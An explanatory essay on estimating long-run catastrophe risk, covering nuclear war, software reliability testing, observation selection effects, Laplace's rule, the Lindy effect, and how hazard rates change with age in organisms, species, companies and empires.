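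This is a fair objection to using the same probability every year, but war can still be certain when each year's risk depends on earlier years. In the calm-and-crisis example, the year after a crisis is calm, with no immediate risk of war, just as Nye describes. War is still certain in the end because the world eventually drifts into new crises. Nye needs the stronger claim that people's choices will keep reducing the danger, fast enough for the yearly risks to add up to a finite total. He says that the right choices can reduce probabilities "in principle", and he recommends lowering the risk in the near term and relying less on nuclear weapons over time. But he doesn't show that governments will do this indefinitely, and one lesson learned in 1962 isn't enough evidence that they will.

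Rendall (2022) defends the claim of inevitability in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, writing that any event with a non-zero probability over a finite period is "all but inevitable, given long enough". He cites Avenhaus and colleagues in support, although they found that a steadily falling risk leaves a chance that war never comes. Taken literally, his statement is false for any risk whose total over all time is finite. He has a better reply to the objection that people can influence the danger. He observes that people also have some control over murders and pandemics, but a city with ten murders a year can expect another one in the next decade unless something changes drastically.

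That last condition matters, and Rendall repeatedly states it. He raises the objection that his argument proves too much, since it might seem to make war inevitable whatever anyone does. He answers that nuclear weapons may not be with us for the rest of history. New technology could make them harmless or irrelevant, space colonies might eventually protect civilisation from collapse, and stable peace could spread from regions such as Western Europe, where war between states already seems unthinkable. In the terms of the finite-state argument, he hopes for a state that can no longer lead to catastrophe. The annual risk has to stay low enough, for long enough, to get there. Rendall thinks that this may take a few centuries, and he doubts that the present risk allows so much time.

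Hellman's later chapter also considers a human lifetime rather than eternity. He estimates the risk of nuclear deterrence failing at around 1% a year and treats it as constant, even though he believes it has varied enormously. He thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably contained more than 10% of all the risk in the 66 years since 1955. He uses a constant because nobody knows when the next dangerous period will come. The risk can rise as well as fall. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) judged that the risk had been equivalent to playing Russian roulette about once every fifteen years before Russia invaded Ukraine, and once a year while the war continued.

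If we don't know when the risk will change, it is reasonable to use an average over the next few decades, but not to assume that the average will stay the same forever. The choice between a constant and a falling risk matters less over a lifetime than over eternity. At a constant 1% a year, a child born today would have a 57% chance of seeing a nuclear war within 85 years. If the risk started at 1% a year and halved every 50 years, the chance would still be 39%.

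## Estimating an unknown risk from a record without failure

The calculations so far assumed a known hazard, but nobody knows the hazard for nuclear war or most other catastrophic failures. The usual estimate of a risk, the number of failures divided by the number of periods, doesn't work for an agent that still exists. Such an agent has had no catastrophic failures, so the estimate is zero however dangerous its life has been. A long record without failure is still good evidence against a high hazard, and we can use it to calculate an upper limit.

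If the hazard is a constant h per period, the probability of surviving n periods is (1 − h)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when h is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a drone has made 300 flights without crashing, its hazard is below 1% per flight with 95% confidence, meaning that any higher hazard would have produced that record less than 5% of the time. The probability that the hazard is below 1% need not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible each hazard was before the drone flew.

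The rule gives less assurance about future flights. A drone with a constant hazard of exactly 1% has only a 5% chance of surviving another 300 flights, the same chance it had of surviving the first 300, because its risk on each flight doesn't depend on how many it has already survived. To show with 95% confidence that the drone has at least a 95% chance of surviving its next 300 flights, the owner would have to show that the hazard is below about 0.017%. That would take around 17,500 flights without a crash, about 58 times the current record.

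### Why testing cannot show very small risks

The number of failure-free periods needed grows in proportion to 1/h, so it becomes impractical for very small hazards. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a computer system whose probability of failure must be no more than 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years, but these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten. Under the rule of three, showing that a system meets the requirement would take about 3.4 million years of running without failure.

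Such a strict requirement can make sense because many copies of a system can run for a long time. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers a similar standard for aircraft, 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

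Fixing each bug as it is found and extrapolating the improvement may not save engineers enough time. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the 23rd would take an average of 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

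Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing each one improves the program less. In one command and control system, testers had run the software for 22 times its estimated mean time to failure by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. A repair can also introduce a new fault. If testing is the only evidence, gaining confidence in the repair requires another long run without failure.

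Fast testing helps when a system receives inputs rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month could pass through the necessary tests in 16 days, if each test took a tenth of a second. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs every second, so its tests cannot run much faster than normal use. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that faster computers have made very extensive simulated testing feasible. They add that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that checks the answers is correct.

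The tests may also not be independent. If the drone has a flaw that appears only in icy weather, 300 summer flights provide almost no evidence about it. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, find that assuming independence can make an assessment far too optimistic, because software with a high probability of failure may still be very likely to pass a long series of related tests. They derive confidence bounds that account for doubt about independence and apply them to the safety system of a nuclear power plant.

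### What near misses add

Near misses can help if people can measure separately how often they occur and how often they turn into disaster. Suppose the drone's engine stalled on 30 of 3,000 flights and restarted every time. The owner then stalls the same type of engine 2,000 times on the ground, and it fails to restart ten times. Multiplying 1% by 0.5% gives a crash risk from stalling of about 1 in 20,000 per flight. From the 3,000 flights alone, the owner could only conclude that the risk was below 1 in 1,000. The estimate leaves out every other cause of a crash, and it assumes that engines restart as reliably in the air as on the ground.

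Nobody can run that second experiment for nuclear war. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) compiles 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but does not attempt to calculate a probability. That would require judging how close each incident came to nuclear war, and experts disagree about this. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, American forces dropped depth charges to bring a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the commanding officer ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow its launch. By other accounts, the submarine never came close to firing it.

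Without such judgements, a count of near misses adds nothing to the rule of three. There were about 60 incidents in the 73 years from 1945 to 2018, and none led to nuclear war. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/60, or 5%, on the chance of war per incident. Multiplying this by 60/73 incidents a year gives 3/73, or 4.1% a year, which is the bound we would get from 73 years without nuclear war if we ignored the incidents. The number of incidents cancels out because a longer list lowers the bound per incident in the same proportion as it raises the number of incidents per year. The estimate changes only if we have some other reason to think that, say, 1% of such incidents would lead to war (0.8% a year) or only 1 in 10,000 would (0.008% a year).

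### When only survivors can look back

A record may also be clean because a catastrophe would have killed the people keeping it. Imagine 1,000 isolated island communities, each with a 50% chance of destruction in every century. After ten centuries, about one community remains. Its historians would find no past catastrophe and might conclude, with 95% confidence, that the hazard was below 26% per century. A visitor who counted the ruins on the other islands would not make this mistake. Researchers call this an observation selection effect. It is a particular concern when estimating the risk of human extinction, because people can study their past only if humanity has survived.

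Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimate how high the risk of extinction from natural causes could be, given how long humanity has survived. Their method covers unknown natural dangers as well as known ones such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. They assume the annual risk is constant and calculate how high it would have to be to make surviving this long very unlikely. At the annual risks in the 10% column below, humanity would have had a 10% chance of surviving this long. At those in the last column, the chance would have been one in a million.

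| Start of the record | Years survived | Annual risk at 10% | Annual risk at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

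The rule of three is the same calculation with 5% in place of 10%, and for 200,000 years it gives 1 in 67,000. The bottom row depends most on the assumption that modern humans face the same natural risk as their predecessors, since several species of *Homo* have died out in the past two million years.

To test for observation selection, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that early humans had to take some step, such as developing language or science, before they could study their own history. In the simplest of their four models, this step happens by chance at a constant rate. However low that rate is, the 10% bound for the 200,000-year record loosens only from 1 in 87,000 to roughly 1 in 50,000, and the stricter bound loosens only from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000.

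The effect is small because a high extinction rate also changes how old the survivors are likely to be. Suppose the step takes a million years on average, but the extinction risk is 1 in 1,000 a year. Almost every such species dies out first. The few that succeed take about 1,000 years on average, because a species that took much longer would probably be extinct already. Scientists in a surviving species would find a history far shorter than 200,000 years. A long record is therefore still evidence of a low risk, even though only survivors can examine it.

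Two other models, in which the step becomes more likely over time or consists of several stages, behave in much the same way unless early success is almost impossible. In the fourth model, the step takes a fixed amount of time, which produces the same bias as in the island example, where everyone looks back at the same date. If science could not appear until 190,000 years after the first modern humans, every species that developed it would have survived at least that long, and only the last 10,000 years of the record would be informative.

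Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find the fixed-time model implausible. With an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is about 1 in 500 million (they give 1 in 200 million). Someone who explains humanity's record by such luck has to believe that science was even less likely to develop unusually early. They also point to signs of art and advanced tools in parts of Africa 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This counts against a fixed timetable, though it does not show that science could have come equally early.

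They then check their bounds against records that depend less on human survival. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. By one estimate, very large volcanic eruptions occur every 17,000 years, a rate that would exceed the 1 in 87,000 bound if each eruption killed everyone. But the most severe eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and people in South Africa thrived before and after it. These checks work less well for a disaster that would have killed our ancestors along with most other mammals, because if one had happened in our recent past, we would not be here to find it.

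The bounds apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. They don't cover nuclear weapons and other new technologies, which have existed for only a tiny fraction of the 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate the difference with President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and one in two. If only 0.1% of nuclear wars led to extinction, the extinction risk that year would still have been more than four times their most cautious bound for natural causes.

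### Projecting an unknown rate forward

An upper bound on the hazard is useful for caution, but it does not give a probability of surviving. Calculating that probability requires a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible hazard before we look at the record. We can then calculate the probability of surviving under each hazard and average the results.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace did this in 1814 for an urn containing an unknown mixture of black and white balls, as Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, recounts. Let drawing a black ball stand for failure. If every hazard h between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at first, the chance of surviving n periods is the average of (1 − h)ⁿ over that range:

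S(n) = 1/(n + 1)

After n periods without failure, Laplace's rule gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of failure in the next period and a chance close to one half of surviving another n periods. The rule of three put that chance of survival at 5% because it used the highest hazard the record had not excluded, whereas Laplace's rule averages over all possible hazards.

The agent whose hazard was 1/(t + 1) in period t had the same survival curve, but that agent became safer over time. The mixture of balls in Laplace's urn never changes, so the expected hazard falls only because each further period of survival makes high hazards less plausible.

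Ord uses this distinction to explain the Lindy effect, the tendency for things that have lasted longer to have longer futures. A book in print for 300 years will probably outlast one in print for three. Taleb, who popularised the idea, associates it with things that grow stronger under stress. Ord shows that it can also arise when each thing's hazard stays constant over time. His example is a radioactive particle of unknown type. The longer it lasts, the more likely it is to belong to a long-lived type, though the particle is no more stable than before.

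The same thing happens in a population whose members have different constant hazards. The most fragile die first, so the average hazard of the survivors falls. This selection is one possible explanation for the falling hazard that Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. To tell selection from real improvement, researchers would have to inspect individual members or test the same one repeatedly.

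The Lindy effect can hold even for an agent whose hazard rises with age. Ord considers hazards that rise as a power of time, for example in proportion to age or to its square, when the overall level is uncertain and could be arbitrarily close to zero. Survival still gives an observer more reason to expect a long future, because the evidence that the agent's overall hazard is low outweighs the rise with age. The effect disappears if the hazard rises exponentially, as it does in human old age.

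An obvious weakness of Laplace's prior is that it gives a new agent a 50% chance of failing in its first period, whether that period is a day or a century. The choice of period hardly matters after a long record. An agent that has lasted 2,000 centuries has about an even chance of lasting another 2,000, whether we apply the rule to years or to centuries. But for a new agent, or one facing a new danger, the choice of period can determine the estimate.

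The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached a similar forecast by assuming that we observe a thing at a random moment in its life. There is then a 95% chance that its remaining life is between 1/39 and 39 times its present age. Ord reports that Gott tested this on the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his 1993 article appeared, and that all 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within the predicted range. But the range is very wide, and the method ignores everything except age, so it would give a 90-year-old woman an even chance of living to 180. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a critique of Gott's rule, argues that the prior should include any known time scale, such as the length of a human life.

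A gamma distribution makes it easier to include such knowledge. It has two parameters, a and b, and its mean hazard is a/b. A blog post that is also called *The Lindy Effect* gives the rule for updating it: after the agent survives for a time t, b becomes b + t and a stays the same. In continuous time, the survival probability is

S(t) = (b/(b + t))ᵃ

and the expected hazard after time t is a/(b + t). The parameter b works like a failure-free record that the agent already had at the start. For a given mean, a smaller a puts more probability on hazards close to zero. In the table, the expected hazard at the start is always 1% per century.

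| Prior | Survives 100 centuries | Survives 1,000 centuries | Survives 10,000 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard known to be 1% | 36.8% | 0.005% | about 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| a = 2, b = 200 | 44.4% | 2.8% | 0.04% |
| a = 1, b = 100 | 50.0% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| a = 0.5, b = 50 | 57.7% | 21.8% | 7.1% |

Uncertainty raises the chance of survival in every row. This holds generally for any period longer than one step, because a hazard below the average adds more to long-run survival than an equally likely hazard above the average subtracts. The rows stay fairly close for the first 100 centuries and then differ enormously, as survival comes to depend on the probability each prior gives to very low hazards.

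The same mathematics applies to discounting, the economic practice of valuing a benefit less the later it arrives. According to Ord, Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that uncertainty about a constant discount rate can make the effective rate decline over time. In the very long run, the effective rate approaches the lowest rate that has any probability, because the contribution of every higher rate shrinks to almost nothing. *Extinction risk and longtermism* applies this to Stern's and Ng's estimates of extinction risk, 0.1% and 0.01% a year. If the two are equally credible, the average annual risk is 0.055%. But humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years is then 18%, the same as under a constant annual risk of about 0.017%.

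An agent with a constant but unknown hazard has a chance of lasting forever only if there is a positive probability that the hazard is exactly zero. Under all the priors so far, the survival probability tends to zero, though often very slowly. If the hazard is certain to exceed some positive floor, Ord finds that survival eventually returns to exponential decline and the Lindy effect fades.

That probability can have practical meaning for software, since a program may contain no faults. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that good design practice and formal proof are evidence for a "probability of perfection" rather than for a particular small failure rate. The forecast can still depend heavily on what we believe about the program if it does have faults.

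Suppose a program has a 10% chance of being perfect and has already handled 1,000 demands without failure. If we spread the other 90% evenly over all possible failure rates per demand, the chance that it handles the next 1,000 is 99.6%. If we assign the whole 90% to a failure rate of 0.14% per demand, the chance is only 48%. No other way of assigning the 90% gives a lower figure, because 0.14% is low enough to make the clean record plausible but high enough to make a failure likely before long. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive worst cases of this general kind, which let an assessor who cannot defend one exact prior still give a cautious forecast.

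*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a practical way to use such forecasts. Bishop and colleagues call it "confidence bootstrapping". An operator of self-driving cars first deploys them only as widely as a conservative forecast justifies. As the cars accumulate safe driving, the forecast improves and the operator can deploy them more widely. Each forecast covers a limited period, so the operator never has to claim that the cars will be safe indefinitely.

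### Uncertainty as a reply to Thorstad

The difference between averaging hazards and averaging survival probabilities matters in the debate over humanity's long-term prospects. Suppose we think the extinction risk is equally likely to be a constant 1% or a constant 0.0001% per century. The chance of surviving 10,000 centuries is about 10⁻⁴⁴ at the higher risk and 99% at the lower, for an average of 49.5%. Averaging the hazards first gives a risk of about 0.5% per century and a survival chance of about 10⁻²², which is far too low given those beliefs.

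The expected hazard in this example falls quickly for anyone who survives, although the true hazard stays constant at either 1% or 0.0001%. The expected hazard is about 0.5% at the start, 0.27% after 100 centuries and 0.007% after 500. By then the probability of the higher rate has dropped from one half to less than 1%.

This weakens Thorstad's argument that even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting a billion years requires an extremely low risk per century. That is true if we are certain of the rate, but if we are not, a credence of slightly more than 1% in a risk of 10⁻⁸ per century is enough for a 1% chance of lasting that long, even if the rest of our credence is on humanity dying out soon. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Nick Beckstead's view that, with so much uncertainty, it would be overconfident to give survival for a billion years a very high or very low probability.

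Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, makes a related reply in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. He assigns some probability to humanity reaching a state of near-zero risk, perhaps with the help of advanced AI, instead of averaging over constant rates. He illustrates this with a 10% chance that such a state is possible and, if it is, a 10% chance that humanity would otherwise survive long enough to reach it. These odds reduce the value of preventing a catastrophe by a factor of about 100, which Adelstein considers minor compared with the number of people who might live in the future. He argues that Thorstad would have to be almost certain that no such state is within reach to conclude that the value is small.

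However, the result depends almost entirely on the prior. If we lower our credence in the 0.0001% rate from 50% to 1%, the chance of surviving 10,000 centuries drops from 49.5% to 1%, and at a credence of one in a million it drops to about one in a million. We cannot tell from the record which credence is right, because humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for only about 80 years. Surviving that long is about 83% as likely at a risk of 20% per century as at a risk of practically zero, so the evidence barely favours the lower rate.

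More elaborate models have the same problem. Sepulveda-Jimenez estimated the probability that civilisation will collapse beyond recovery within 1,000 years, using several assumptions about how the hazard changes over time. The median estimates ranged from about 1% to 49%, and nearly all of that difference came from those assumptions. He could constrain only the natural background risk with direct evidence, and he took that figure from the work of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues.

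Adelstein can fairly answer that Thorstad also needs a prior, and that assigning near-zero credence to very low rates is a strong claim to make without evidence. But a commenter on Adelstein's post observes that his reply changes the argument for reducing existential risk. It now also depends on the premise that some technology, if people use it well, can bring all other risks close to zero. Many people who accept that the future could be very large do not accept that premise.

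Averaging over possible constant rates also raises the value of reducing risk less than it raises the chance of survival. If the hazard is r in every century, humanity can expect to complete (1 − r)/r more centuries. Cutting this century's hazard by 1% of its level, and leaving later centuries unchanged, adds 0.01r × 1/r centuries. The r cancels out, so the gain is one year whether the risk is 20% per century or 0.0001%. At the lower rate the expected future is much longer, but the cut removes much less risk. Uncertainty between the two rates therefore leaves the expected gain at one year. The same cut can be worth much more only if the hazard itself falls over time, and not just our estimate of it.

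## Checking whether risk rises or falls with age

Researchers can test whether a hazard changes with age by studying records of how long organisms, species, companies and states last. Some hazards rise with age, others fall or stay level, and the same kind of agent can follow different patterns at different times.

### What makes a hazard rise, fall or stay level

Engineers often describe the life of a product with a bathtub curve, which plots hazard against age. The hazard starts high, drops to a long level stretch, then climbs again. Early failures come mostly from defects. In a new batch of drones, the few with badly soldered joints soon crash, leaving the well-made ones. Learning can also lower the early hazard, for instance when an operator discovers which weather to avoid. In the middle stretch, most failures come from outside shocks such as lightning, which destroy old and new drones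 alike. The hazard rises at the end because of wear.

Losing redundancy can raise the hazard even if no part wears out. Suppose a machine has two pumps but needs only one, and each working pump has an independent 10% chance of breaking for good in any year. The machine fails in its first year only if both pumps break, which has a 1% chance. Its hazard is 5.6% in the fifth year and 7.8% in the tenth, because a growing share of the surviving machines have only one working pump. The hazard then levels off near 10%, the hazard of a single pump.

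*Cliophysics*, a study of African polities, finds that political systems in some countries also follow a bathtub curve. It suggests that a new polity goes through unrest, settles down as the government satisfies or absorbs its opponents, and later becomes vulnerable again as it loses legitimacy. More than 70% of the countries with this pattern had serious or extreme scores on an index of state fragility.

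Statisticians often summarise the direction of a hazard with the Weibull shape, a number k in the formula

S(t) = exp(−(t/b)ᵏ)

where b sets the time scale. The hazard is proportional to age raised to the power k − 1, so it falls with age if k is below 1, stays constant if k equals 1, and rises if k is above 1. Doubling the agent's age doubles its hazard if k is 2, and cuts it by 29% if k is 0.5. No single value of k can describe a whole bathtub curve, which first falls and then rises.

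An agent with k below 1 will still eventually fail, because (t/b)ᵏ grows without limit for any positive k, but failure can come much later. An agent with a 90% chance of surviving its first year has about a 0.003% chance of surviving 100 years if its hazard is constant. If k is 0.5, that chance is 35%, and it drops to 0.003% only after 10,000 years.

### How a group's hazard can fall when no member's does

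In a hypothetical group of 1,000 agents that nobody can tell apart, half are fragile, with a 20% hazard every year, and half are robust, with a 2% hazard every year.

| Year | Fragile agents at start of year | Robust agents at start of year | Group's hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 11.0% |
| 5 | 205 | 461 | 7.5% |
| 10 | 67 | 417 | 4.5% |
| 20 | 7 | 341 | 2.4% |

The group's hazard falls by more than three quarters, although each agent is as likely to fail in year 20 as in year 1. It falls because fragile agents fail sooner, so robust agents make up a growing share of the survivors. The last column describes the group, so it doesn't show that individual agents become safer with experience.

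Hidden differences between agents can even conceal ageing. If every agent's hazard grew by 3% of its level each year, it would be 75% higher by year 20, yet the group's hazard would still fall from 11% to 3.7%. A constant hazard in a group may therefore mean that age makes no difference to any member, or that the members are ageing while the weakest drop out at a rate that offsets the increase.

### Organisms

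The human death rate rises exponentially with age from early adulthood, according to *Regularities in human mortality after age 105*. Demographers call this the Gompertz pattern. *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis*, a 2023 press release from the Santa Fe Institute, gives the doubling time as about six to seven years. If the rate doubles every seven years, a 100-year-old is about 1,000 times as likely to die in the next year as a 30-year-old.

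The rise may stop at extreme ages. *Human mortality at extreme age* fits survival models to records from Italy, France and an international database of people who lived past 110. A constant hazard after age 108 fits all three datasets well, with a 49% chance of surviving each further year (95% confidence interval 47% to 50%). The data also make it implausible that human lifespan has a fixed limit of 130 years or less, though at that survival rate a person of 108 has only about one chance in 6.5 million of living to 130.

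The main doubt is that the recorded ages may be wrong. Suppose clerks listed a few 95-year-olds as 110. These people are less likely to die within the year than those who really are 110, so they make up a growing share of the survivors and hold down the group's hazard. Saul Newman showed that random errors of this kind could produce a false plateau in an earlier analysis of Italian data. Wachter (2018), in *Hypothetical errors and plateaus*, replied that Newman's model required implausibly high error rates at extreme ages. The Italian analysis used 3,836 specially collected records of deaths after 105, and the way Italy registered births ruled out the supposed clerical errors for people over 110.

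Wachter's reply answers that objection better than it answers a second one, that changes in medicine and living conditions can also make the rise in mortality appear to slow. If mortality at very old ages falls from decade to decade, people who reach 108 benefit from improvements that came after they were 100, so their hazard appears to rise more slowly with age. *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* cites work by Feehan in which the Gompertz pattern fits poorly in France and Italy but reasonably well in Sweden and the Netherlands. It concludes that the plateau is not a universal biological law. Even if the plateau is real, it may not mean that individuals stop ageing. The frailest people may have died already, or, as with the pumps, the survivors may have no spare capacity left to lose.

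If people did not age and only accidents could kill them, at an assumed rate of one in 2,000 per year, they would live 2,000 years on average. That rate is roughly right for a rich country. Half would die before about 1,400, and 5% would live past 6,000. The rate might be lower for people who stayed young, since many fatal accidents are falls that a younger body would survive. At one in 5,000 per year, the average would be 5,000 years. Ending ageing would therefore lengthen life greatly, but a constant risk of accidents would still kill everyone eventually.

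Not all species age as humans do. In *Diversity of ageing across the tree of life* (2013), Jones, Scheuerlein and colleagues compared three human populations and two other primates with 40 other species of animals and plants. For each, they divided mortality at the age when only 5% of those that reached sexual maturity were still alive by the average mortality between maturity and that age. A ratio well above 1 means that mortality rises steeply with age. Japanese and Swedish women had some of the highest ratios, and a tortoise had the lowest.

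*Perspectives of Homo sapiens lifespan extension* objects that this ratio leads to absurd classifications, such as placing the great tit close to the hydra, a tiny freshwater animal that hardly seems to age. According to the critique, the great tit is placed there only because so many die from causes unrelated to age that few grow old. This is a good reason not to read the ratio as a measure of biological decay. The ratio still describes the hazard over the ages that most great tits reach, but it cannot show what would happen to a bird that lived in safety.

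In *Variation in actuarial senescence does not reflect life span variation across mammals*, Péron, Lemaître and colleagues (2019) analysed zoo records for 96 mammal species and found that the risk of death rose with age across them. But ageing explained only 35 to 50% of the variation in lifespan between species, depending on body size. The rest came from differences in mortality among young and prime-aged animals, so a species can be long-lived without ageing slowly.

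The naked mole-rat, an African rodent, seems to be an exception among mammals. In the captive population described in *Naked mole-rat mortality rates defy Gompertzian laws by not increasing with age*, the estimated risk of death never exceeded 1 in 10,000 per day, or about 3.6% a year, over more than two decades. It was slightly higher in the first months of adulthood than later. An earlier set of records, in which 12 of 86 animals aged 15 or over died, gives a similar figure of about 1 in 12,000 per day. The evidence is thinner for the oldest animals because the last recorded death in the main data was at just under 18 years, so the estimate beyond that age depends on animals that were still alive when their records ended. These data rule out a steep early rise in risk, but not a later one.

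### Species

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed a law of constant extinction. As *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* explains it, an old group of organisms in a given ecological setting is as likely to die out in the next interval as a new one. Van Valen plotted, on a logarithmic scale, the share of fossil groups that survived to each age. The line on such a plot is straight if the risk of extinction stays constant with age, steepens if the risk rises, and flattens if it falls.

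Van Valen's explanation, the Red Queen hypothesis, is that a species has to keep adapting just to hold its position, because its competitors, predators and parasites are adapting too. Learning and improvement would normally lower the hazard, but here the improvements of those other species cancel that effect.

Later tests give mixed results. *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* and *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* both use a statistical model that estimates from fossil records how extinction risk changes with a lineage's age. The insect study covers the end-Permian mass extinction, about 252 million years ago.

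| Group and period | Estimated shape | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dinosaurs, Late Cretaceous as a whole | 1.08 | 0.86–1.30 |
| Dinosaurs, before their decline | 0.72 | 0.30–1.26 |
| Dinosaurs, last 10 million years | 1.48 | 1.05–1.93 |
| Insects, before the end-Permian crisis | 2.26 | 0.61–4.73 |
| Insects, during the crisis | 9.17 | 2.39–18.73 |
| Insects, after the crisis | 1.77 | 0.74–3.24 |

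In both groups, the evidence of a rising hazard is clear only in bad times. The insect study suggests that old lineages may have adapted too closely to the world before the crisis. It overstates its case when it takes the results for the calmer periods as support for Van Valen. A shape of 2.26 would mean that the hazard more than doubles when age doubles, and the interval includes both that and a falling hazard. The crisis estimate is also imprecise. It implies that doubling a lineage's age multiplied its hazard by almost 300, while the bottom of the interval implies a factor of 2.6.

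Marine fossils often show the opposite pattern, with older genera (groups of related species) surviving better. In *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026) ask whether hidden differences between genera could produce this pattern on their own. They simulate genera that each have a fixed toughness. For each time interval in a large database of marine fossils, they add as many new genera as appear in the record, then remove as many as died out, starting with the least tough.

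This model explains 25% of the variation in survival between genera of different ages, but it overestimates how well old genera survive, because a genus that has survived one disaster is certain to survive any milder one. Tikhonov and colleagues then add luck by multiplying each genus's toughness by a random factor at every extinction event, which raises the share explained to 64%. When they also allow toughness to grow or shrink steadily with age, the fit hardly improves, and the best estimate of the change in toughness is close to zero.

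This is strong evidence that selection can account for the overall trend, but it doesn't rule out that some genera became tougher. The model allows for only one steady change shared by all genera, so gains in some could cancel losses in others. It also fits some events badly. Two relatively mild extinctions, which removed 12% and 14% of genera, killed unusually many very old ones. Past survival may have been a poor predictor of survival under the particular stresses involved.

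Part of the disagreement about Van Valen's law comes from the fossil data. *Origins of Biodiversity* points to gaps in the record, differences in how biologists define species and genera, and the contrast between crises and ordinary times. It finds some evidence that age affects extinction risk, but the risk rises with age in some cases and falls in others.

### Companies

Theorists have proposed several patterns for how a company's risk of failure changes with age. New firms may be vulnerable because they lack skills and business relationships. Their starting capital may instead protect them for a few years, after which the weak ones fail. Old firms may accumulate rules that make change difficult, or become so specialised that they cannot adapt when the market changes.

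In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) tested these ideas on 26,561 publicly traded North American firms between 1950 and 2009. They estimated survival both by assuming a constant hazard and with methods that let it vary by age. In every business sector, the hazard was approximately constant and firms had a half-life of about ten years. Somewhat fewer firms disappeared in their first few years than expected under a constant hazard, perhaps because they had just raised money on the stock market.

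The half-life estimate depends on how the calculation treats firms that still existed in 2009. It is 10.5 to 12 years if they are included, but only seven if they are left out, because that discards the longest-lived firms. The definition of death is a larger problem. Daepp and colleagues count a firm as dead when it stops reporting sales, and 45% of these deaths were mergers or acquisitions. Only 8% were bankruptcies or liquidations. Many of the "dead" firms carried on inside another company, so the study is a better measure of how long a firm stays listed and independent than of how long it avoids ruin. It also measures age from when a firm first reports sales in the database, not from its founding. This leaves out much of the period that *On the Mortality of Companies* describes as a "valley of death", when start-ups run out of working capital.

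A constant hazard also does not easily explain very old firms. Daepp and colleagues calculate that at a rate of 0.1 per year, about 4,500 of 100 million companies would survive for 100 years and none for 200. Yet several companies in Japan and Europe have lasted for centuries. At 0.058 per year, their estimate when they include the surviving firms and assume a constant hazard, about 900 would reach 200 years. But neither rate can explain Kongo Gumi, a Japanese firm that lasted from 578 until 2006. Hidden differences between firms are a natural explanation, since even a small minority of unusually safe companies would account for nearly all the very old ones.

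### States and empires

Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found that the lifetimes of ancient empires fit a constant hazard, meaning an old empire was no more likely to collapse than a young one. His sample contained only about 40 empires, all from before 600 CE. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the analysis with 168 empires from the past five thousand years. They lasted 298 years on average. A constant hazard with that average predicts a median of 207 years, and the actual median was 210. A statistical test showed no significant departure from a constant hazard.

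Ciliberti acknowledges that passing such a test doesn't prove that the hazard was constant. He also took the average for his predicted curve from the data he tested it against, which makes a good fit easier to get. And he compared whole distributions of lifetimes instead of estimating the hazard at each age, so he could have missed a moderate change in the hazard early in life.

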